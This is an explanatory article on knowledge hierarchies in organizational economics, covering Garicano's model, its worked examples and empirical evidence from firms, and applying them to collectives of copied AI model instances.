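# Knowledge hierarchies when expertise can be copied for free

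## What does it mean for an organization's expertise to be free to copy?

Organizational economics studies why firms exist, how large they grow and how they divide work and decisions among their members. One line of research explains a firm's structure by two costs. The learning cost is the cost of giving one member one more piece of knowledge. The communication cost is the share of a knowledgeable member's time that each request for help takes up. When the learning cost is high and the communication cost is fairly low, a firm does best to train a few people deeply and let everyone else handle the common problems and pass on the rest. Economists call such an organization a knowledge hierarchy, and Luis Garicano published the standard model of it in 2000. Its workers take on problems first, and its solvers spend their time helping with the ones the workers cannot solve.

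With AI models, a company pays the learning cost only once. It can then run thousands of copies of the trained model at the same time, each with all the expertise that training produced. Developers now run such copies as agents, which are programs that pursue a task on their own and use software tools, and they often put many agents on one job. Many AI agents working on a shared task, or for a shared principal (the person or body they act for), form an AI collective. Such a collective can have an expert in every position even though only one model had to be trained.

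### Why human expertise is scarce

Knowledge does not wear out with use. A repairer who has diagnosed a faulty valve a thousand times has no less skill left for the next one. Expertise is still scarce because people keep it in their heads.

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) distinguishes rival goods, which only one person or firm can use at a time, from nonrival goods, which any number can use at once. Romer's example of a nonrival good is a design. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a hard disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 a year, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design.

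Unlike a design, even a skill as simple as adding is tied to a human body, which cannot be in two places at once or work on many problems at the same time. When the person dies, their skill is lost. Teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first, while photocopying a design takes almost no work compared with drawing it up.

Some knowledge can be written down and copied, and manuals and databases are full of it. But much of what experts can do is tacit, which means they built it up through long practice and cannot turn it into rules for someone else to follow. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, treat this as the defining feature of knowledge work, and it is why the people who hold tacit knowledge become bottlenecks. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in their survey *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, describe the resulting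 problem for every organization, which must decide who should know what, whom they should ask, and how many people of each type the work needs.

A hypothetical repair firm shows why organizations tend to put experts above novices. The firm has one expert and ten novices, each with time for ten four-hour jobs a week. The novices have learned the common faults in a short course, and these faults account for eight jobs in ten. Only the expert can diagnose the rest. If all eleven work alone, the novices finish 80 of their 100 jobs and the expert finishes all ten, for a total of 90 repairs a week.

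Now suppose the expert stops doing repairs and instead answers calls from the novices about the hard cases, of which there are 20 a week. If each call takes two hours, the calls fill the expert's 40-hour week, and the firm finishes all 100 jobs, ten more than before.

The arrangement makes sense because calls are short and training is expensive. If each call took four hours, the expert could answer only ten of them and the firm would be back at 90 repairs. If the firm could turn its novices into experts for free, all eleven could work alone and finish 110 repairs. But training people would mean paying for ten long apprenticeships so that each novice could handle a problem that comes up twice a week, and ten extra repairs are unlikely to cover the expense. The economist Harold Demsetz, whom Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote, stated the principle as "Direction substitutes for education".

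### What copying a model does

An AI model's expertise is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are a computer file, so anyone who has the file can load it on more machines. Each running instance, or copy, has the same weights.

This puts the model on the design side of Romer's line, along with ordinary software, which could always be copied. But programmers had to spell out the rules of ordinary software, so it carried only the knowledge that people could put into words. A model learns from examples, so it can also carry the part of expertise that used to require an apprenticeship. As Ide and Talamàs describe it, training encodes something like tacit knowledge in the weights, in a form that machines can transfer but people still cannot read.

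"Free to copy" describes every copy after the first, which is enormously expensive. The research group Epoch AI noted in a March 2025 essay on what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property that developers commonly trained leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs (specialized chips for AI computing), while running one instance took only a few dozen.

The essay also works out what this does to the incentive to train. Write T for the computing spent on training, I for the computing spent on running copies, and f(T, I) for output. The argument has two assumptions:

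- With training fixed, twice the running computation supports twice the copies and yields twice the output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
- Developers can trade one kind of computing for the other. Cutting training by a factor x leaves output unchanged if they raise running computation by a factor x^c, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

Setting x equal to T in the second line gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first line. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, doubling both kinds of computing quadruples output. The trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, so the formula is unreliable far outside it. Within that range, it explains why developers put so much into training a single model, because every copy benefits from that training. The repair firm would not teach every novice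 about a fault that each would see once in ten years, but a developer running a million copies of a model might well train it on that fault, because one of the copies would encounter it every few minutes.

### What copying leaves costly

Even when expertise is free to copy, the number of experts is limited because each copy needs computing power to run. Ide and Talamàs make the general point that even nonrival knowledge produces nothing without rival resources. According to a second essay from Epoch AI, running costs arise with every use, so a developer cannot spread them over many users as it does the cost of training, but the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, which makes the burden less lasting than it looks. However, developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each request. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and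 AI Governance* points out that when performance depends on this, each copy needs more computing power and a developer can serve fewer copies at once.

The remaining costs come from context, which the weights do not contain. Anthropic's 2025 guide for developers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines context as the tokens (words and fragments of words) that a model works from when it produces its output. In practice, these are the instructions, messages and observations available to one copy. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes how a model computes internal states as it reads text and can use them to answer later questions, while its weights stay unchanged. A copy can therefore use a new fact immediately, but the other copies do not learn it.

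The repair firm should keep its knowledge of how a valve fails in the model's weights, because that knowledge is the same for every customer and changes slowly. The fact that a particular customer's valve was new in March belongs in context because it is local and recent. Training could hardly have supplied it, since a model's weights freeze when training ends, as *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI agents, notes. Developers can alter weights afterwards, but Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that changing even one fact by retraining or editing risks side effects on the model's other abilities. They also observe that one set of weights may serve millions of users and cannot distinguish between them.

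Copies can tell one another what they have seen, but each receiving copy has to take the message into its own context, which is limited. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that artificial agents can transmit and process information almost instantly, in contrast to the slow pace of human speech. Because of the context limit, this claim holds better for transmission than for processing. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, a model needs more time and money as its context gets longer, which adds up for a business that calls on its agents thousands of times a day.

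Quality suffers as well. In the usual model design, every token can affect every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and doubling the length of a context quadruples the number of pairs. Anthropic reports that all models recall the contents of a context less accurately as it grows, though accuracy falls more gradually in some. Zhou and colleagues add that models tend to miss material in the middle of a long text. Reading a colleague's message thus uses up context that the copy needs for its own work, much as a telephone call takes up part of the expert's week. But a firm short of expert time can start another copy, provided it pays the running cost and briefs the new copy.

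Facts go missing when one agent briefs another. In one common arrangement, a lead agent sends subagents to investigate parts of a question. Anthropic describes subagents that may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, which is at most a tenth of what a subagent read if it read 20,000. The shorter text usually helps the lead agent, since most of what the subagent read was of no use. But whoever writes a summary has to guess what will matter, and Anthropic cautions that aggressive summarizing can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later.

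Engineers could instead hand over the entire context, which is as easy to copy as any other file. The recipient would then have to read all of it, and the two copies would begin to differ again with their next observation. Shared notes outside the model help, and they preserve facts that would otherwise be lost when a session ends. But the system still has to find the right note at the right moment, and Zhou and colleagues point out that when the search misses, the system behaves as though it had never stored the fact.

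Some writers expect this cost to shrink a great deal. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines a firm run by copies of its chief executive and supposes that a central model could absorb what all the copies learn. Patel gives the essay a 25% chance of being roughly right.

### Three meanings of "decentralized"

People who ask whether AI will centralize organizations may mean different things. They may be asking where problems get solved. Discretion is the share of problems that workers solve without asking anyone, and an organization with high discretion is decentralized in this sense. They may instead be asking who holds authority, the right to make decisions that bind others. Or they may be asking about concentration, the degree to which a few large organizations, rather than many independent ones, carry out the economy's activity.

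Discretion, authority and market concentration can vary independently. If the repair firm made experts of all its novices, nobody would need to telephone anyone, so each worker would have full discretion. The owner would still set the prices, assign the jobs and be able to dismiss any of the eleven, so authority would be as centralized as before. The town could have one such firm or fifty.

AI research uses the word "decentralized" in ways that are easy to misread. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) concluded that sufficiently advanced AI agents would make firms both larger and "more decentralized". Here the word refers to how a firm divides up its work internally, so the two results are consistent, though they would seem contradictory to a reader thinking of concentration.

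Free copying may make AI collectives less centralized in who makes decisions, since a worker with the solver's knowledge has little reason to ask the solver for help. This reasoning covers only expertise, though, and a copy may still need a fact that is in another copy's context.

Free copying of expertise could make production either less or more concentrated in large firms. If any business can rent copies of the same model, as Ide and Talamàs assume, a small firm no longer lacks expertise that a large one has. But Hadfield and Koh ask why one big firm does not carry out all production. Economists since the 1930s have mainly answered that coordinating people is difficult, and Hadfield and Koh suspect that many of the difficulties would not limit a firm of AI agents.

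Authority is the hardest of the three to predict from costs. Copies with identical weights might not need a boss if they had all seen the same things, because each would decide as any other would. But two copies with different contexts can reach opposite conclusions about a job they share, and the collective then needs a way to settle which conclusion binds them both.

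## How do learning costs and communication costs shape a hierarchy?

Garicano's 2000 paper, *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, models work as solving problems. Each worker meets one problem per period, and produces one unit of output if they know the solution and nothing if they don't. Garicano orders the problems from most common to rarest and gives each a position Z. The frequency of problems at that position is f(Z), which falls as Z rises, and the share of all problems between 0 and z is F(z).

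An agent whose knowledge covers this line from 0 to z can solve a share F(z) of the problems and pays a learning cost of c per unit of length. Learning to solve a rare problem costs as much as learning to solve a common one, but the knowledge is used less often.

### A worker with nobody to ask

A lone worker chooses z to maximize F(z) − cz. One more piece of knowledge adds f(z) to expected output and c to costs, so the worker keeps learning until f(z) = c and does not learn the solutions to rarer problems.

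Economists usually assume that problems follow an exponential distribution, f(z) = λe^(−λz), where λ measures how quickly problems become rarer along the line. When λ is high, a little knowledge is enough to solve most problems, because a few common ones make up most of the work. With λ = 1, the first unit of knowledge covers 63% of problems, the second another 23% and the third less than 9%.

If c is 0.1, the lone worker stops learning at z = ln 10, or about 2.30, which is enough to solve 90% of problems. The learning cost is 0.23 units of output per period, which leaves a net output of 0.67. A hundred such workers would each learn the same 2.30 units but use the last half unit in only six or seven periods out of a hundred.

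### Adding someone to ask

Suppose that workers can ask for help, and that each request takes up a share h of a period of the helper's time. In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assume that the helper bears all of this communication cost, even when the helper doesn't know the answer, since the helper has to hear the problem to find out. They also assume that h is less than 1, so explaining a solution takes less time than doing the job. In the repair firm described earlier, h was 0.5, since a call took half as long as a job.

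The organization chooses how many layers to have, how many agents to put in each, what each layer should learn, and whom its agents should ask and in what order. It aims to maximize net output per head. Garicano proves that any optimal arrangement has four features.

One feature of the hierarchy is specialization. Every agent either produces or solves problems, and all the producers know the same things. If everyone did some of both, they would all have to learn the common problems that they meet in production as well as the rare ones that colleagues bring them. If some members do all the production and the rest do all the answering, the group gets through the same work, but each member has only one set of problems to learn.

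The knowledge of different layers also does not overlap. A solver hears about a problem only after a worker has failed to solve it, so the solver never uses what the worker knows and doesn't need to learn it. However, people may have to learn common faults before they can master rare ones. The main results of *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies* (Chen and Suen, 2017) hold whether or not supervisors must learn everything their subordinates know.

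Workers learn the common problems and solvers learn the exceptions, which managers call management by exception. The proof works by swapping problems between the two groups. Suppose the workers know a problem that occurs in 5 jobs out of 100, while the solvers know one that occurs in 10 out of 100 and takes just as long to learn. If the groups trade, everyone still has the same amount to learn and the organization can solve the same problems, but the workers make five fewer calls to the solvers per 100 jobs. Such swaps keep reducing calls until no solver knows a problem more common than any the workers know.

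Long before Garicano's proof, the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended a similar idea, the "exception principle", in *Shop Management*. He described the manager of a large business swamped by letters and reports because he thinks he must initial every one. Taylor wanted such managers to receive only condensed summaries. Garicano's argument adds that a matter should reach the scarce expert only if it is too rare to be worth teaching everyone below to handle.

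Finally, the organization is a pyramid. If n₀ workers each face one problem per period, and the layers below layer l can solve every problem up to Z, then layer l receives n₀(1 − F(Z)) questions and needs hn₀(1 − F(Z)) agents to answer them. Each layer solves some of the questions it receives, so the next layer receives fewer and can be smaller.

These four features describe the best arrangement, but a group still has to discover it. In a laboratory experiment that followed Garicano's set-up, Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) had groups decide who would learn what. When the task called for varied knowledge, it was efficient for one member to learn the rare material and help the others when needed. Most groups eventually found an efficient division of labor, but some settled on an inefficient one.

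### Exact solutions

The exponential distribution makes the model easy to solve because it is memoryless. After a layer has solved the problems it knows, the remaining problems become rarer at the same rate as the original set did. Every layer of solvers therefore faces the same decision, learns the same amount, z₁, and has the same span of control, s. If passing a problem up is worthwhile once, it is always worthwhile, so in theory the hierarchy has no limit on its number of layers, though in practice the upper layers soon shrink to less than one person.

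Let z₀ be what a worker learns, y the net output per head, and K the cost of having the layers above deal with one problem that a worker could not solve. Then:

- A worker keeps learning until the last piece of knowledge saves as much as it costs, so λe^(−λz₀)K = c.
- A solver spends only a share h of a period on each question, which makes the cost of knowledge per question h times as large. The matching condition is λe^(−λz₁)K = hc.
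- Dividing one condition by the other gives λ(z₁ − z₀) = −ln h.
- Each layer of solvers leaves a share e^(−λz₁) of its questions unanswered, and the next layer is smaller in that proportion, so s = e^(λz₁).
- K covers the solver's time and knowledge, plus K again whenever the solver fails, so K = h(cz₁ + y) + K/s.
- A worker's time is worth one unit of output, less the worker's own learning and the expected cost of help, so y = 1 − cz₀ − Ke^(−λz₀).

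Eliminating K and y leaves four formulas:

- span of control: s = λ/c − ln h
- solver knowledge: z₁ = (1/λ) ln s
- worker knowledge: z₀ = (1/λ) ln(hs)
- discretion: 1 − 1/(hs)

λ/c is the ratio of what the first piece of knowledge earns to what it costs. Spans are wide when problems are predictable or learning is cheap, and they grow without limit as c approaches zero. The term −ln h is positive because the communication cost h is below 1, but logarithms change slowly, so even a large fall in h adds little to the span.

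The shape of the pyramid determines how much solvers must know, because a layer s times as large as the one above it must answer all but one in s of the questions it receives. Workers' discretion depends on how much time their solver has. A solver can take 1/h questions per period and has s workers, so each worker can send up at most a share 1/(hs) of their problems and must solve the rest.

The formulas for workers hold only when hs is greater than 1. Below that point, communication costs are so low that workers learn nothing and pass every problem on.

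### A worked example

This example keeps λ = 1 and c = 0.1 from the lone worker and sets h = 0.2, so answering a question takes a fifth as long as doing a job. The span is 10 + 1.61, or about 11.6, and workers solve about 57% of their own problems. Every 100 workers send up about 43 questions each period. The lowest layer of solvers answers about 39 and passes on the other four. The organization needs about 9 solvers per 100 workers, counting all layers.

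| | Baseline (c = 0.1, h = 0.2) | Communication cost halved (h = 0.1) | Learning cost halved (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span of control | 11.6 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Discretion | 57% | 19% | 77% |
| Worker knowledge | 0.84 | 0.21 | 1.46 |
| Solver knowledge | 2.45 | 2.51 | 3.07 |
| Questions per 100 workers | 43 | 81 | 23 |
| Solvers per 100 workers, all layers | 9.4 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| Net output per head | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

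Organizing this way raises net output per head from the lone worker's 0.67 to 0.82. Most of the gain comes from lower learning costs, which fall from 0.23 to 0.10 per head because workers learn about a third of what they would alone and only the few solvers learn more. Gross output per head rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, because the hierarchy solves nearly every problem but about one agent in twelve no longer produces.

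### Cheaper learning and cheaper calls

Halving the learning cost happens to raise net output here by about as much as halving the communication cost, but it has a very different effect on discretion. Workers learn more and ask less, so discretion rises from 57% to 77%. Because each worker makes about half as many calls, a solver can support almost twice as many workers.

When each call takes half as long, workers have less reason to learn, and discretion drops to 19%. They make nearly twice as many calls, so the total load on the solvers hardly changes and the span rises only from 11.6 to 12.3.

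The learning cost c and the communication cost h also differ in whose knowledge grows when they fall. When c falls in the example, workers and solvers each add 0.62 units, and the gap between them stays at −(ln h)/λ. A fall in h widens that gap. Chen and Suen describe the same contrast in the standard models, where lower learning costs lead everyone to learn more without changing their relative standing, while lower communication costs shift problem solving toward the upper layers.

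The small rise in the span depends on the exponential distribution. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models firms before generative AI with two layers and problems spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that version, worker knowledge is proportional to the communication cost. Suppose workers solve 80% of their problems when a call to an expert takes 0.4 of a period. Each worker then uses 0.08 of an expert's time, for a span of 12.5. If the time per call falls to 0.2, workers solve only 40% of their problems and make three times as many calls, so the span drops to about 8. Discretion falls in both versions when calls take less time, so a fall in discretion is a safer prediction than a rise in the span.

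The effect of cheaper communication on the number of layers is harder to determine. Cheaper referrals make an extra layer more attractive. But solvers may also learn more because they serve more people, which leaves less for a layer above them to do. In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg conclude that cheaper communication adds layers and that cheaper learning removes them. *Coase Meets Bellman* (2019) studies a variant where the cost of referring problems is proportional to their value. Higher communication costs again lead to fewer layers, with relatively more of the knowledge in the lower ones. Chen and Suen use far weaker assumptions and find that the effect of communication costs could go either way without further restrictions. The prediction that cheaper communication adds layers therefore depends partly on the particular functions used in the models.

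The exponential formulas cannot answer this question because they describe a hierarchy with no top. Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg's 2012 model adds a top by requiring each firm to have exactly one person in charge. A firm then needs a large output before another layer pays for itself. According to the survey, a firm that grows by adding a layer requires less knowledge of everyone below it, because a few new experts cost less than retraining the whole workforce. If the firm grows without adding a layer, it must teach everyone more so that its managers don't run out of time.

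### Why nobody goes straight to the right expert

Questions in this model move up one layer at a time, so some take up the time of a solver who cannot help. In the baseline example, this happens with four problems out of every hundred. The workers, in the survey's phrase, "don't know what they don't know". A worker who fails at a problem can't tell whether it is slightly unusual or extremely rare, so the most efficient choice is to ask the person who handles the next most common set of problems.

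If workers could label a problem they couldn't solve, they would take it directly to a specialist in that kind of problem. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, point out that the organization would then not be hierarchical. Workers would not need to refer problems up through successive levels to keep easy questions from reaching the most knowledgeable people.

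Labeling questions by type would also change what solvers learn. Without labels, all the solvers in a layer must know the same things, because any question may reach any of them. If a repair firm's novices could reliably tell a hydraulic fault from an electronic one, the firm could train one expert in each and pay for each kind of training only once. Labeling is hardest when knowledge is tacit, so Garicano's hierarchy fits expert judgment better than work with a good manual and index.

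### People of unequal ability

In the 2000 model, everyone starts out the same and could take any job. In the 2005 paper (published in a journal in 2006), some people learn more easily than others, and everyone chooses a job and a team in a market. The least able become workers, the next group first-layer solvers, and so on up to the most able at the top. Within each layer, abler people work under abler superiors, because they pass up harder questions and an expert's time is worth most when subordinates have already dealt with the easy ones.

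Workers who can ask for help learn less than they would alone, while those at the top learn more because a large team uses their knowledge. Pay therefore rises faster than ability. In one of the paper's numerical examples, when the communication cost h falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the standard deviation of earnings drops from 0.119 to 0.091 among workers and the self-employed but rises from 0.132 to 0.243 among managers and team heads. Some people in the middle earn less than before, even though the technology has improved.

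The paper also shows that the hierarchy doesn't have to be a firm. Workers could pay independent consultants for advice, as patients pay doctors, or sell the problems they can't solve, as lawyers do when they refer a client for a fee. With perfect information, both arrangements lead to the same assignment of people and the same earnings as a firm. Learning and communication costs therefore determine how problems move between people, but not whether those people work in one organization or several.

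### What the model leaves out

The equivalence between firms and markets no longer holds once people can hide what they know. A consultant may claim more expertise than they have, and a client may pass off a hard problem as an easy one. The survey describes work by Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo in which one-off deals between the two are inefficient for this reason. An arrangement like a professional partnership, where the experts own the output and pay the producers partly by results, is more efficient.

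Garicano's original model has no such conflicts. Everyone reports honestly and works fully, and the solvers only supply answers, so they don't need the right to overrule anyone. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) bases its hierarchy on monitoring, which Garicano set aside. Its tasks differ in how well others can monitor them, and agents at higher levels send reports that affect the pay of those below. Authority in that model depends on who can credibly judge whose work. That kind of hierarchy might survive a change in c or h even if the change removed the need for expert help.

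Workers in Garicano's model also learn nothing from the answers they get. According to the survey, the same problem has zero probability of coming up twice, so remembering a solution would be useless. A real novice who has asked for help with a stuck valve will probably recognize the next one, so we should expect workers to handle more problems themselves as they gain experience, even if learning costs stay the same.

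No one waits in line in Garicano's model, because solvers can handle exactly as many questions as arrive. The time spent passing a problem upward matters only through the wages of the people involved. Other theories, including Roy Radner's and that of Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, make delay the main reason for having a hierarchy. Chen and Suen add a delay charge to Garicano's model each time a problem moves up a layer. As the charge increases, the firm removes layers and trains everyone in the remaining layers more. If the number of layers is fixed and problems follow an exponential distribution, the range of problems handled expands most at the bottom, because a problem solved there avoids every later delay.

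Problems are also independent, so one worker's solution never affects whether another's will work. Agents in the same layer do not interact, and workers need a colleague only for solutions they have not learned. Two repairers in such a firm, for example, would never have to agree on when to shut off a building's water or notice that they had promised the same spare part to different customers.

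## Do real firms respond to these two costs as the model says?

In the model, cheaper learning lets workers handle more problems themselves, while cheaper communication leads them to refer more problems to their managers. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction on American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*.

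The 2013 working paper behind the article illustrates the idea with two occupations. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide matters of war and peace, because consulting the government at home took too long. Once communication became faster, governments took those decisions back. New technology also gave nurses enough information to diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor.

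### Who decides in a factory

The data on how firms were organized come from telephone interviews with plant managers in the summer of 2006. The firms had 50 to 5,000 employees and were in the United States and seven European countries. To get honest answers, the researchers didn't tell the managers that interviewers were scoring them, or tell the interviewers how well the firms were doing. In the working paper, Bloom and colleagues matched the answers from 950 firms with records of the technology each firm used between 2000 and 2006.

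They measured three aspects of organization:

- Plant manager autonomy combines how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters with how far the manager controlled hiring, new products, and sales and marketing.
- Worker autonomy means that workers mostly set their own pace and also mostly divided up the tasks themselves. Only about 8% of firms met both conditions.
- The span of control is the number of people who reported directly to the plant manager, typically six or seven.

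Two kinds of software served as proxies for easier access to knowledge. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems bring a company's records of stocks, orders, production and finance into one database. If a fire shuts down a factory's supplier of filters, the plant manager can use the system to see how many filters are left and which customers' orders are most urgent, then reschedule production without asking headquarters. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software helps production workers solve technical problems on their own. Data networks connecting a firm's sites served as the proxy for easier communication.

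ERP might also let headquarters send out orders more easily, which would make the comparison less clear. In a separate survey, IT managers rated their agreement with statements about their ERP systems from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 for the statement that the system gave managers better information and 2.8 for the statement that it helped pass on information and directives faster.

The estimates below compare firms in the same country and industry, after allowing for differences in size, education and other characteristics.

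| Technology | Outcome | Prediction | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager autonomy | Higher | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Data network | Plant manager autonomy | Lower | −0.19 standard deviations |
| CAD/CAM | Worker autonomy | Higher | +10 percentage points |
| Data network | Worker autonomy | Lower | −4 percentage points (not significant) |
| CAD/CAM | Plant manager's span | Wider | +28% |
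| Data network | Plant manager's span | Either way | −2% (not significant) |

The main results confirm every clear prediction except the network's effect on worker autonomy. That estimate has the predicted sign but is statistically significant only in some of the alternative versions that Bloom and colleagues ran. The CAD/CAM results also call for caution, because only about 3% of the sample had the software.

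The opposite signs for plant managers are harder to attribute to a hidden trait, such as a taste for new technology. Firms with ERP were also more likely to have a network, so such a trait would tend to push both estimates in the same direction. The opposite signs are also hard to explain with rival theories of the firm. Both technologies should have given plant managers more autonomy if they mattered because they helped units coordinate, or less if they mattered because they gave headquarters better information about the plants.

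The effects are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if ERP spread to another 20% of firms, average plant manager autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. They consider this substantial because it matches the effect of raising the share of college graduates by 38%.

These results fit the model only loosely, because the interviews measured something closer to authority than to discretion. Garicano's solvers only answer questions, whereas a headquarters that has to approve an investment can also refuse it. The findings therefore suggest that firms tend to move the right to decide toward whoever can easily get the knowledge to decide well. That is a plausible extension of the theory, but it isn't part of the original model.

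ERP is also an imperfect stand-in for an AI model's expertise. A manager can use it to look up how many filters are in stock, a local fact that changes every day, but still needs experience to decide what to do. So the better-supported half of the evidence on knowledge that is easier to obtain is about access to local facts, which copying a model does not provide. CAD/CAM comes closer to substituting for expertise, but the evidence on it is thinner.

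### Using telephone prices to look for cause

Firms choose their own technology, so in the comparisons above, the way a firm makes decisions could be affecting its technology rather than the other way round. For example, senior managers who want to keep control might install networks to help them do so. To better isolate the effect of technology, Bloom and colleagues looked for reasons for adopting it that were unrelated to how a firm made decisions.

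For networks, they used the price of leased lines, which are permanent data connections between two sites. Prices differed between countries partly because governments had opened their telecommunications markets at different speeds. High prices should reduce network use most in industries that rely heavily on networks. If networks centralize decisions, plant managers in those industries should have relatively more autonomy in a country with expensive lines, such as Poland, than in one with cheap lines, such as Sweden.

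The data fit this prediction. Where lines were expensive, network-heavy industries had fewer networks and their plant managers had more autonomy. For ERP, the researchers compared firms by their distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, is based. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had more autonomy.

Both methods support the direction of the effects, but the estimated sizes are hard to believe. The estimated effect of a network grows from −0.19 to −2.77 standard deviations, enough to move a plant manager from about the 92nd percentile of autonomy to the 8th. The ERP estimate grows about tenfold, to 1.88, and comes from only 161 firms. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that prices and distance predict adoption less strongly than they would like. When they use both methods at once, the network estimate is no longer statistically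 significant.

### When colleagues talk to each other

Other research has found mixed results. Maria Guadalupe and Julie Wulf found that American firms that invested more in communication technology had more levels of management, which fits the view that easier communication adds levels, but they found no change in the number of people reporting to the chief executive.

However, *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* reports the opposite pattern for tools such as JIRA and Smartsheet, which teams use to share plans, messages and progress reports. The study uses more than 20 million online career profiles and 26 million job listings to track 3,017 public firms from 2010 to 2019. It compares changes at firms that adopted the tools with changes at firms that did not. After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by about 3%, and job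 ads for non-managers put 5% to 7% more emphasis on skills suited to decentralized work.

This is a problem for any general claim that easier communication centralizes decisions. The likely explanation is that the tools mostly help colleagues talk to each other. A team that can see its own schedule and settle its own clashes needs a manager less for this work. Garicano's model leaves out coordination between colleagues. Its prediction concerns communication between a worker and someone who knows more, and the evidence from data networks supports it only for that kind of communication.

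For AI collectives, the direction of messages may therefore matter as much as their cost. Cheap messages to a better-informed lead agent could shift decisions to that agent, while cheap messages between subagents could make some of its work unnecessary.

### Growing firms and law offices

The model also predicts that a growing firm needs less knowledge in its existing layers if it adds a new one, and more if it doesn't. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (2015), Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg tested this on French manufacturers. They sorted each firm's employees into up to four layers by occupation and used wages as a sign of how much people in each layer knew.

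In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg highlight the main result that wages within a layer respond very differently to growth depending on whether the firm reorganizes. Average wages in the existing layers fell when firms expanded and added a layer, but rose when firms expanded a little and kept the same layers. A theory in which growing firms simply pay everyone more would not explain the fall. Part of it could come from moving the best-paid people into the new layer, which lowers the average in the layers below even if nobody takes a pay cut.

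In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) found related evidence in American public companies, inferring each company's layers from online résumés. If many people move from one job to another within a company and few move back, the second job probably ranks higher, while jobs that people move between in both directions probably belong to the same layer. The Covid-19 pandemic gave drug makers a sudden rise in demand and a difficult new problem. In the October 2025 version of the paper, their number of layers rose by 2.5% to 4% relative to other companies, which is less than half a layer for a company with ten.

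Law offices resemble the textbook hierarchy more closely than factories do. Associates handle the routine work and take harder questions to partners. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data from the 1992 Census of Services to estimate that this division of labor raised American law offices' output by at least 30%, compared with what it would have been if lawyers in the same office had not specialized this way. They also found, as the theory predicts, that more knowledgeable partners worked with more knowledgeable associates and led larger teams.

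Garicano and Hubbard calculated the 30% figure by fitting the model to lawyers' earnings, so it is an estimate of what hierarchy is worth if the model is right. The matching of partners and associates is more direct evidence, though good lawyers might also work together for other reasons, such as reputation. The strongest support for the theory comes from studies that Garicano or Rossi-Hansberg co-wrote, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

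### Firms that adopted AI

Recent studies have begun to look at AI directly. Ewens and Giroud measured a company's AI adoption by the share of its job postings that listed AI skills, and compared each company with itself over time. Across 1,491 companies, a one-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with about 0.6% fewer layers, which is less than a tenth of a layer for a company with eleven layers.

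Ewens and Giroud tried four measures of AI adoption, and all four were associated with fewer layers. But each result was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and they call the tests "under-powered" because companies rarely change their number of layers. The layer count also depends on the method. Their revised version uses more résumés and finds an average of six layers per company instead of ten, although it still finds that companies became flatter after adopting AI.

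Tania Babina and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*. As firms invested in AI, the share of junior employees in their workforces rose, and the share of middle managers and senior staff fell. Their workforces also became more educated, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI simply replaces the need for people to learn.

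The knowledge-hierarchy model predicts fewer layers when learning gets easier, but other theories predict the same thing for different reasons. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, assumes that AI reduces the time a manager spends on each worker. If each manager can then supervise 32 workers instead of 10, a firm with 1,000 workers can go from three layers to two. Farach leaves out the extra questions that workers ask in Garicano's model when help is easier to get, so nothing offsets the time saved.

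Counting layers therefore cannot show which cost AI has lowered. A better test would measure how much workers decide without help, as Bloom and colleagues did. If AI mainly makes knowledge easier to acquire, workers in flatter firms should solve more problems themselves. If it mainly saves managers' time, they might solve no more than before.

Surveys of recent job cuts are even harder to interpret. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a figure from the consulting firm Korn Ferry that about 41% of employees said their company had cut management layers in the previous year. Companies cut managers for many reasons, and the figure does not separate firms that use AI from firms that don't.

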